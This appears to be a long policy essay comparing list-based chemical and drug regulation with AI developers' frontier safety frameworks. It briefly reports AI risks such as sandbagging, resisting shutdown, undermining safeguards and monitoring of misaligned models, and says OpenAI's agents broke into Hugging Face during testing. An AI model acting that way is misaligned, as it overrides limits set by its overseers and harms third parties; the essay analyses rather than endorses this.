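Industry's main objection to the PFAS proposal concerns fluoropolymers, such as the coating on non-stick pans. *The EU's Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Ban* argues that these materials are a separate class from small PFAS. Their molecules typically weigh more than 100,000 daltons, several hundred times as much as PFOA, so living things are unlikely to absorb them. They also dissolve poorly in water and spread less easily. *Fluoropolymers as Unique and Irreplaceable Materials* makes a similar case, but acknowledges that earlier rules on individual PFAS led companies to switch to other PFAS that might be similarly toxic.

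ECHA's risk committee accepted that there is limited evidence that fluoropolymers themselves build up in living things or poison them, but it argued that factories release smaller PFAS when they make fluoropolymers, and that disposal releases more. *Global Inventory of Fluoropolymer Production Plants and Their Associated PFAS Environmental Contamination* makes the same argument about the whole life cycle. A pan can therefore be safe to cook with even though the factory that made its coating polluted a river with PFOA or GenX.

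That evidence supports strict limits on factories and waste more directly than a ban on the finished material. The updated proposal moves partway in this direction. It would let PFAS manufacturing continue indefinitely within average emission limits, on the assumption that factories can control their emissions well enough without producing less.

Supporters of the group ban also point to persistence. If a regulator wrongly permits a chemical that lasts for centuries, people will still be exposed to it long after the regulator has corrected the mistake, whereas the harm from a chemical that breaks down in a week mostly stops when sales stop. This is a reason to restrict untested PFAS sooner than untested chemicals in general, though it does not show that every PFAS is toxic.

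### Fourteen subclasses of flame retardant

American regulators have tried to assess a smaller group. In 2015 a coalition petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to ban organohalogen flame retardants from children's products, upholstered furniture, mattresses and the plastic casings of electronics. Organohalogens are carbon compounds that contain a halogen, such as bromine or chlorine. The petition covered only the flame retardants that manufacturers mix into a material without bonding them to it, because these can escape into house dust. CPSC's staff advised rejecting the petition because the chemicals had little in common except that they contained a halogen and were used as flame retardants. The commissioners granted it in 2017 and asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, how to assess the class.

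The National Academies' *A Class Approach to Hazard Assessment of Organohalogen Flame Retardants* (2019) inventoried 161 of these flame retardants and compared their structures, physical properties and predicted biological effects. The committee concluded that the chemicals could not be assessed for hazards as a single class but could be divided into 14 subclasses. It recommended making the subclasses as broad as possible and called it unrealistic to assess hundreds of chemicals separately. The finding counts against using one very broad class, but it does not support a return to regulating one chemical at a time.

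Much of the committee's plan deals with missing data. If many members of a subclass have good data that agree, CPSC can apply the result to the whole subclass. If only one or two members have good data, CPSC could use that data to predict the toxicity of the rest. If no member has been studied, CPSC should not infer that the subclass is safe. It could begin with computer models and tests on cells and zebrafish, or use data on similar chemicals outside the subclass.

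The hardest case is when data on the tested members conflict. CPSC could then redraw the subclass, order more tests or apply the most cautious conclusion to every member. The committee called the last option a policy decision, because the data alone cannot determine how cautious a regulator should be.

CPSC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Organohalogen Flame Retardants (OFRs)* states that no CPSC rule prohibits these chemicals in the four product types, and that the agency's 2017 guidance is not binding. According to the document log in CPSC's *Organohalogen Flame Retardant Chemicals Assessment*, the most advanced subclass had a contractor's draft risk assessment in July 2025, ten years after the petition. Grouping reduced the number of assessments from 161 to 14, but CPSC first had to develop methods for assessing a class.

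A complete ban on the group would still leave manufacturers an alternative outside it. *Organophosphorus flame retardants are developmental neurotoxicants* reports that use of organophosphorus compounds, many of which contain no halogen, has risen since manufacturers stopped using the chemical family that includes pentaBDE. It cites evidence that some are as toxic as older flame retardants. The study used clusters of rat brain cells, so it cannot show how household doses affect children.

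Broad groups are easier to adopt when membership has mild consequences. California's biomonitoring programme, which measures chemicals in people's bodies, defined one of its groups as brominated and chlorinated organic compounds used as flame retardants (*Identifying Chemical Groups for Biomonitoring*). A new compound of this kind is included as soon as manufacturers use it as a flame retardant. If it proves harmless, the state has wasted some laboratory time but has not forced any business to close. A regulator could monitor a broad group while banning only part of it.

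### Rules based on a harmful property

Some rules cover substances according to the harm they cause. EU law, for example, sets criteria for classifying a substance as a carcinogen, and in 2023 it added classes for hormone disruptors. Companies must apply the criteria to their own substances, even those that no authority has examined. Official classification can trigger other rules. With some exceptions, companies may not sell substances to the public if the EU has put them in its top categories for cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm.

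A rule based on a property can cover a substitute with a completely different structure. For example, a ban on hormone disruptors would cover Pergafast 201, a receipt developer that is not a bisphenol, if tests confirmed the authorities' suspicion that it disrupts hormones.

But somebody has to do those tests and report the results honestly. Howard found that most companies selling BPS told their customers it had no hazards, although ECHA's risk committee suspected it of many of the same effects as BPA. Rules that wait for an official classification avoid this problem but take longer to apply, as with the EU's ban on hazardous bisphenols in food packaging. A property rule also covers only the harms it names, so a ban on carcinogens would not have protected the mechanics who used n-hexane.

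### Comparing alternatives before a switch

In an alternatives assessment, a company or regulator compares possible replacements for a chemical before anyone adopts one. The assessor first asks what job the chemical does and whether a different material or design could do it, then rules out replacements with known serious hazards and compares the rest on toxicity, exposure, performance and cost.

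*Chemical alternatives assessment of different flame retardants* shows why one measure of safety is not enough. It ranks flame retardants by the concentration in air that workers should be able to breathe without harm. The limit for aluminium diethylphosphinate is 60,000 micrograms per cubic metre, more than five times the 10,760 for aluminium trihydroxide. But the higher limit was extrapolated from an experiment in which animals swallowed the substance, and EPA has raised a possible concern about the substance's effects on the developing brain. The study says a full comparison must also cover fire performance, the product's life cycle, and social and economic effects.

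The United States has required this kind of review for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals since 1994. A company must notify EPA at least 90 days before it introduces a substitute, and EPA decides whether the substitute is acceptable for each use. EPA accepted HFC-134a as a refrigerant in the programme's first year. In 2015 it withdrew its approval of several HFC uses because of their effect on the climate. In *Mexichem Fluor v. EPA* (2017), a federal appeals court held that EPA could not use this programme to make companies replace HFCs they had already switched to, since HFCs do not deplete ozone. In 2020 Congress gave EPA a separate power to phase down HFCs. An assessment can only use the evidence available at the time, so the regulator also needs the power to revise it.

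Evaluations of such programmes have mostly measured use of the original chemical. The Swedish study of REACH authorisation found that use fell, but neither it nor the figures from Massachusetts show whether companies chose safer replacements.

### Essential use

An essential-use rule bans a substance or group by default and allows only the uses that society needs. Governments adopted the best-known version under the Montreal Protocol in 1992. It allowed a use of an ozone-depleting chemical only if the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and only if no acceptable alternative was available.

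Governments applied the test strictly to halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers. In 1993 they approved no new production for essential uses in 1994, because users could draw on recycled stocks. They allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers for about two decades, until drug companies had developed replacements. Many of the new inhalers used HFCs, which warm the climate. They were also more expensive, and the average out-of-pocket price of a common asthma inhaler in the United States rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 in 2008. The Montreal Protocol is still good evidence that governments can end exemptions once alternatives exist.

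In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the European Commission promised to phase out PFAS except where they are essential for society. It published criteria in 2024 that closely resemble the Montreal test, but they are not binding until lawmakers write them into a particular law. ECHA's socio-economic committee instead asked whether the costs of banning each use would exceed the benefits. The two tests can lead to different decisions. Nobody needs fluorinated ski wax for health or safety, so an essential-use test would ban it even if the replacement were expensive.

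The reach of a ban also depends on whether its exemptions cover specific uses or whole sectors. Boursorama reports that the Commission has promised to ban PFAS in everyday products such as clothing and pizza boxes, with exceptions for sectors such as defence and health. An exemption for the whole defence sector could cover a soldier's ordinary raincoat as well as a component that has no substitute. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, wants temporary exemptions for specific uses that have no alternative. A European pharmaceutical federation has warned that its members will move production abroad unless medicines get clear and lasting exemptions.

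*Essential Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) in Our Society of the Future* proposes keeping the essential uses of PFAS and recovering the fluorine from them, and says that good alternatives will take substantial research and time. From 2032, laws in Maine and Minnesota will ban most products with intentionally added PFAS unless the state finds the use "currently unavoidable". Neither general ban has started, so there are no results to evaluate.

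### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemicals according to their purpose. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on living processes. Under the treaty's general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the treaty permits, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

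The treaty also has three lists, called schedules, that determine which chemicals governments must declare and which factories international inspectors check most closely. A chemical missing from the schedules is still illegal as a weapon. Chlorine is in none of them because industry uses it in huge amounts, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection body, found that Syrian forces broke the ban by dropping it on people.

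Soviet scientists developed the Novichok nerve agents from the 1970s, and the chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed the programme in 1992, before the treaty opened for signature. Governments did not add the agents to the schedules until November 2019, more than a year after attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. The attack was already illegal under the treaty, but until the listing, governments did not have to declare Novichok agents specifically, and inspectors had no routine duty to look for them by name.

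In August 2020, two months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled two of the new entries but matched none of them, even though some covered whole families of molecules. The general purpose criterion still applied to the agent.

A ban on a purpose depends on evidence of intent. A factory can make a toxic chemical for pesticides and later divert it, so inspectors have to judge whether the amounts and equipment fit the stated use. Governments can also disagree about which purposes the Chemical Weapons Convention permits. The convention allows the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol containing relatives of fentanyl into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The convention's members did not decide until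 2021 that using such aerosols was inconsistent with the law enforcement exception.

Broad wording can also cover unintended cases. American prosecutors used the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention to charge Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and letterbox. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court decided that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a local crime. AI developers whose usage policies ban harmful purposes, whatever the topic, also have difficulty proving intent and setting sensible limits.

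### Drug analogues and drug classes

Drug law began with lists of named substances, and illegal chemists learned to alter the molecules. In the early 1980s, some sold relatives of fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, that were not yet listed under American law. Congress responded in 1986 with the Federal Analogue Act, which lets prosecutors treat an unlisted drug as if it were in the strictest category when its structure is substantially similar to that of a tightly restricted drug. They must also show that it has a similar or stronger effect, or that the seller claimed or intended that it would. The law applies only to drugs meant for human consumption, so some sellers labelled theirs as bath salts or plant food.

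The test is flexible, but its results are hard to predict. Chemists have no agreed measure of substantial similarity, so each side can call experts who disagree, and the jury decides. A verdict about a drug in one trial does not settle its status in the next. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court also required proof that the defendant knew the drug was illegal or knew the features that made it an analogue.

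Class scheduling replaces that judgement about similarity with a structural definition. A chemist can compare the molecule with the definition, so a prosecutor no longer has to argue about similarity in court. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned all fentanyl-related substances, defined by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule. Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025. China, where many of the suppliers operated, introduced its own class control in May 2019.

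The definition includes many molecules that nobody has tested. Some of the others have little opioid effect, and American officials reported at least one that appeared to block the opioid receptor, as the overdose treatment naloxone does. Critics of the class ban feared that it would discourage research on such molecules and punish people for selling inactive ones, the same objection that fluoropolymer makers raise.

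Britain went further with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which bans the supply of any substance that alters mental functioning, with exceptions such as alcohol, nicotine and medicines. The government's 2018 review found that more than 300 retailers had stopped selling these drugs. But street dealers took over some of the trade, and synthetic cannabinoids remained a problem among homeless people and prisoners. Two trials over nitrous oxide collapsed in 2017 because it is also a medicine, and in 2023 the government listed it by name.

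### Did class controls cause the rise of nitazenes?

Nitazenes are opioids that act on the same receptor as fentanyl but have a different core structure, so the fentanyl definitions do not cover them. Researchers at the Swiss company Ciba first made them in the 1950s. Some are stronger than fentanyl. The EU's drugs agency (EUDA) reported that all seven new synthetic opioids notified to its early warning system in 2024 were nitazenes. It also reported that nitazenes were involved in about 48 per cent of drug-induced deaths in Estonia in 2023 and 28 per cent in Latvia.

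All four conditions for displacement were present. Demand for opioids continued, old scientific papers described how to make nitazenes, and most nitazenes were legal to produce in China. The same action on the opioid receptor that attracts users also stops people breathing. The order of events also fits displacement. European laboratories reported ten new fentanyl derivatives in 2017 but hardly any a few years later, by which time nitazenes had begun to appear. When governments listed isotonitazene, one of the first to spread, suppliers moved to other nitazenes.

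The dates only partly fit this account. Isotonitazene was on sale in the EU by April 2019, a month before China's class control took effect. Suppliers may have been preparing, since China had promised the control in December 2018 and the American one was already in force. Nitazene deaths in Europe rose most clearly from 2023, which is a long delay if suppliers simply switched from fentanyls to nitazenes. In Estonia, police had broken up much of the fentanyl supply in 2017, before China acted. The Taliban's ban on opium also cut Afghan poppy cultivation by 95 per cent in 2023, according to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, and dealers may have expected a shortage of heroin.

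There is also no good comparison group, because Chinese suppliers sold to the whole world. American law offers a partial test, because two nitazenes have been on its strictest schedule for decades and prosecutors could already use the Analogue Act against sellers of chemically similar drugs. Nitazenes reached the United States anyway, which suggests that American law alone did not determine what suppliers made and that the gap in Chinese law mattered more.

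The class controls probably influenced which opioids suppliers made. The evidence that the controls increased total deaths is much weaker. Most American opioid deaths in these years involved fentanyl itself, which was illegal without a prescription long before the class controls. After 2019, direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States largely stopped, but Mexican traffickers made more of it from Chinese ingredients. A class definition cannot prevent production from moving to another country.

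Britain began controlling nitazenes as a class in January 2025, and China did the same in July. If suppliers now move to a third family of opioids, researchers will have a second case with known dates to compare with the first.

### How the rules compare

The table sets out the main strengths and weaknesses of each type of rule.

| Type of rule | What it covers | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
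| Structural group | Every molecule with a defined feature, including new ones | Long evaluation, and exemptions for useful or harmless members | Companies move to a different structure |
| Harmful property | Any substance that meets the criteria for a named harm | Testing and classifying each substance | Nobody tests the substance, or its maker reports no hazard |
| Alternatives assessment | Replacements that somebody compares before the switch | Time and expertise for each use | The comparison omits a harm, or evidence emerges after approval |
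| Essential use | Every use without an exemption | Decisions about each use, and higher prices | Exemptions are too broad or last too long |
| Forbidden purpose | Any chemical that somebody intends for a banned end | Investigating intent | Intent is hard to prove, and unlisted chemicals get less inspection |
| Drug analogue law | Drugs similar to a listed one in structure and effect | Expert evidence in every trial | Sellers and courts cannot predict what counts as similar |
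| Drug class control | Every variant within a structural definition | Limits on research, and bans on inactive variants | Suppliers move to another chemical family |

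## How a capability gets onto an AI safety list

Before a substance goes on the EU's Candidate List, a public authority has to compile evidence of its hazards, and companies can object. Under a frontier safety framework, the AI developer writes the list itself and decides how much evidence is enough. The developer also tries to list a capability before it has hurt anyone. OpenAI publishes unusually explicit rules for what goes on its list.

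### OpenAI's five tests

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from April of that year, a capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates passes five tests:

1. The risk is plausible, meaning that someone can trace a path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. It is measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of its models that closely track the potential for that harm.
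3. It is severe, meaning that the harm could plausibly reach the framework's threshold for severe harm.
4. It is net new, meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost and with the same kind of attacker, using the tools of 2021 without frontier AI.
5. It is instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people would feel the harm at once or that no feasible measure could remedy it.

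OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it set this threshold high on purpose and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms.

OpenAI tracks three capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It puts five others in a second tier, called Research Categories, because they could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all the tests:

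- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction;
- sandbagging, or performing differently in safety tests than in real use;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources;
- undermining the safeguards placed on the model;
- nuclear and radiological capabilities.

OpenAI promises to study the capabilities in its second tier and develop ways to measure them, but sets no High or Critical thresholds for them. This tier resembles ECHA's evaluation plan, which included BPS as a suspected hormone disruptor for years before the agency listed it.

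OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the scenarios behind each category and recommends changes to the framework. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decisions and can act without the group. A board committee can review those decisions, and the full board can reverse them. OpenAI consults outside experts and the US government, but neither has a vote.

### Thresholds and safeguards

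Each Tracked Category has two capability thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. The 2023 version of the framework also had low and medium levels, which OpenAI dropped when it first changed the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

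| Category | High | Critical | Safeguards at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human help | Security controls, and protection against misuse before outside release |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The same, plus protection against a misaligned model when OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale |
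| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Security controls |

Before releasing a frontier model, OpenAI runs automated tests in each category. It uses a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study.

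If the model has reached High, staff write a second report that identifies each way the harm could happen and matches it to safeguards, with evidence of how well they work. OpenAI can protect against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, or giving access only to people it trusts. It can protect against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, by having other AI systems and people oversee the model's actions, or by denying the model the access it would need to cause harm. The group then assesses the remaining risk and advises the leadership on whether to release the model.

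For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place during development. The April 2025 framework did not specify those safeguards for any of the three categories, and it required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out this omission and notes that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. The framework does suggest a report on such safeguards for a model that reaches High in any category, but only as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy.

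OpenAI may also lower its requirements in a category if another developer releases a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

### What the tests leave out

A capability must pass all five tests to get onto the tracked list. The tests for plausibility and for being net new are fairly easy to pass. Someone can usually describe a plausible route to disaster, and even an old kind of crime may count as net new if AI makes it much cheaper or opens it to less skilled people. The tests for measurability, severity and immediacy exclude many more capabilities.

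Nuclear weapons clearly meet the severity test, and OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked them. In 2025 OpenAI moved them from its main list to the Research Categories, partly because it could not measure the risk properly. It explained that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and it also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse to help build weapons and tests whether they refuse.

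In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) quote a similar argument from the Canadian developer Cohere, which left out nuclear, radiological and autonomy risks because it considered the research on their likelihood immature. A chemical with little toxicity data stays off a list of concern for much the same reason.

The severity test can exclude a frequent harm and admit a rare one that causes fewer deaths on average. Suppose one kind of misuse kills 500 people every year, while another has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing 5,000. The first causes ten times as many expected deaths, but only the second could kill thousands at once. OpenAI's reason for the high bar is that the worst risks deserve attention in proportion to their size. Police, courts and product regulators also have more experience with frequent harms than with unprecedented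 ones. Dividing the work this way is reasonable as long as somebody is dealing with the frequent harms.

Slow harms may also fail the fifth test, even when they are large enough to count as severe. The definition of severe harm does not specify a period, so a fraud costing $30 billion a year would exceed $200 billion in seven years. But banks and police could respond as the losses built up, so the fraud would probably fail the fifth test. Self-improvement passes because OpenAI thinks a sudden acceleration in AI research might be impossible to reverse.

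These coverage gaps exist whether or not anyone exploits them. The tests determine where OpenAI applies its strongest safeguards, but its usage policies and ordinary monitoring still cover harms outside the Tracked Categories.

### How the lists compare

Other developers have chosen similar domains, and two legal texts now name some of those domains. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and, as Stelling and colleagues note, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework.

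The table compares these two texts with the developers' main frameworks as they stood in late 2025. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Yes, under CBRN | Yes, under CBRN | No | Yes, under CBRN | Yes, under CBRN | Yes, under CBRN |
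| Cyberattack | Tracked | Studied, but no threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by a model acting without meaningful human oversight |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Yes | Yes | No | No | Under loss of control | No |
| Model escaping control | Research only | No separate threshold | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Dropped | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Every list includes biological and chemical weapons. The lists differ most on manipulation and on failures of the model itself. Developers that list the same capability may also make very different commitments. One may set a detailed threshold with safeguards attached, while another only promises to test for the danger.

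Some developers have since revised their documents. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced its policy with one whose thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and opportunities for the model to commit sabotage.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the kinds of conduct the law lists. Besides those in the table, the list includes anything a model does without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. No developer in the table has a separate category for these crimes. But the law's cyberattack criterion would not cover an attack in which a human hacker uses a model as an assistant, and such attacks are central to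 OpenAI's criterion.

Every year, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The list of catastrophic harms is not one of those definitions, so changing it would take a new law.

The EU Code requires every signatory to assess four named risks and to look for others. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies still have duties under the AI Act, but they must show compliance in another way if they do not follow the Code.

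### The EU AI Act's two lists

The AI Act itself also regulates by list, but it lists uses of AI instead of capabilities. One list bans certain practices outright, including social scoring, most use of emotion recognition at work and in schools, and manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. The other identifies high-risk uses in eight areas:

- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
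- employment;
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits;
- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- justice and democratic processes.

High-risk systems have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight, among other things. AI used as a safety component in some regulated products, such as medical devices, can also count as high-risk under a separate provision.

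The European Commission can add a use to the high-risk list without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The use must fall within one of the eight existing areas, and its risk must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. In judging the risk, the Commission considers factors such as how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, and how easily someone could correct its results. The last factor resembles OpenAI's fifth test, but the Commission weighs it against the others, whereas failing that test is enough to keep a capability off OpenAI's tracked list.

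The Commission cannot add a ninth area or a new prohibited practice by delegated act. Either change requires Parliament and the Council to amend the Act, as they did in 2026 to ban AI-made intimate imagery. Companion chatbots, for example, fall outside the eight areas, so the Commission could not make them a high-risk use by delegated act even if evidence showed that they were harming many users.

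Legal scholars criticised this limit while the Act was still a draft. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out in 2021 that the Commission could add uses within the listed areas but not new areas. Lilian Edwards, writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2022, called the Act's supposedly risk-based approach arbitrary.

Because high-risk status imposes substantial costs, allowing the Commission to extend it to any industry would let it make choices that normally belong to elected lawmakers. The limit prevents this and gives companies outside the eight areas some certainty. The Commission must review both lists every year and periodically consider whether the high-risk list needs new areas, but it can only propose them. The 2026 amendment shows that lawmakers can still change the categories when there is enough political support.

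### How persuasion left the list and returned

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy. The persuasion category covered a model's ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. A model at the critical level could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

In August 2024, OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories. The persuasion rating raised the model's overall rating to medium. The rules at the time allowed OpenAI to release a model rated medium but not one rated high.

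In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework without making it a Research Category. Its main reasons were that persuasion did not meet the criteria for inclusion, which concern severe harm, and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead address persuasion through measures including restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of influence operations, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

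The first reason is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI had been measuring persuasion for more than a year, so measurement cannot have been the main obstacle. Severity and immediacy are likelier obstacles, since propaganda usually works slowly and investigators would struggle to attribute thousands of deaths to one model's arguments. However, OpenAI did not explain which criteria persuasion failed. Stelling and colleagues criticize its framework in general for stating criteria for including risks without showing how the excluded risks fail to meet them.

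The second reason is weaker, because a capability threshold can still be useful when a risk also needs solutions beyond a single company. Biological and cyber threats need such solutions too, and for both, the same framework calls for OpenAI to contribute to better public policy as well as apply safeguards to its models.

Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and the media, told Fortune in 2025 that downgrading persuasion ignored context, because persuasion can be especially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. OpenAI's restrictions on political uses address part of that concern. But without a threshold, a large improvement in a model's ability to persuade does not automatically trigger stronger safeguards.

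Manipulation returned in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU Code names. SB 53 does not name manipulation, so the Code is the likely reason for its return.

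The new document also seems to set a much lower threshold for harm. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that it defines systemic risk as a foreseeable incident with more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. Those figures closely match the ones in SB 53. The $1 billion threshold is less than a hundredth of the "hundreds of billions" in the Preparedness Framework.

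Manipulation is on the list OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties, but persuasion is still no longer a Tracked Category in the Preparedness Framework, whose categories OpenAI chooses by its own criteria. OpenAI says the framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

OpenAI has also changed the Model Spec, one of the places it moved persuasion to in 2025. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, including human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Under the new version, models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully follow the new version.

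### Scoring the developers' lists

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, published a comparison of developers' frameworks in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted subjects: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each company was scored from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion, based on how firmly and fully its framework addressed the point. Two researchers produced the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

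In the study's revised version, overall scores range from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, and the median is 18 per cent. OpenAI scores 33 per cent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54 per cent. The low scores are unsurprising, because the researchers deliberately set a standard that older industries took decades to develop.

The companies did better at naming familiar risks than at explaining their choices. Nine of the twelve monitor between two and four domains. OpenAI scored highest on coverage of known risks, with 63 per cent, followed by Google DeepMind with 43. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 scored above 10 per cent for explaining why they had left other risks out.

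OpenAI's high score for coverage needs some qualification. Stelling and colleagues credit it with dividing autonomy into several "tracked subcategories", such as sandbagging and autonomous replication. OpenAI's framework lists these as Research Categories, which lack the thresholds and required safeguards of tracked categories. Google DeepMind was the only company whose framework covered all four domains the researchers suggested: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

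Companies did much worse on unknown risks, all scoring between 0 and 10 per cent. The researchers checked whether each company had committed to searching for dangers outside the predefined categories, for instance through open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for any harmful behaviour a model might show. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a process for finding new categories.

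The study is good evidence of what companies have promised in their frameworks, but weaker evidence of what they do. The researchers did not count safety work described only in other documents, such as the open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 Anthropic research paper. A company might also promise a thorough search and then do it badly. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose, so there is some reason for caution about G42's third place.

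### The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had recently found that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and it had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

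OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's revised framework will bring together its safeguards across training and deployment, and better reflect the abilities of future models and the environments they operate in. It gives no publication date for the framework and doesn't announce any new categories.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by the start of December 2026, so there is no new list to compare with the April 2025 one, and no evidence yet that OpenAI will change its five tests.

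OpenAI has since begun monitoring all reinforcement-learning training (in which a model learns by trial and reward) and all evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as its earlier Sol model. This monitoring depends on a model's general ability and how OpenAI is using it, not on whether it has crossed a threshold in a Tracked Category. The strictest security rules still depend on the list, since they apply to Astra and other cybersecurity-related work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that models must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to the public.

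It is less clear who at OpenAI now does this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

The delay matters because OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework. The post also set out safeguards for Astra, but OpenAI chose them for a model it had already built, whereas a framework is meant to settle such requirements in advance.

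## Misuse of AI outside the listed domains

A person who asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon and gets a refusal can give up, try again, go to a different chatbot, or ask for help with a different kind of attack. Only the last option moves harm from a listed domain to an unlisted one.

### What a blocked user might do

Two of the four conditions for displacement nearly always hold for someone who means harm. Demand remains after a refusal, because the refusal doesn't change what the person wants. Usefulness and harm are also linked, because the person finds the help useful for the harm it can do.

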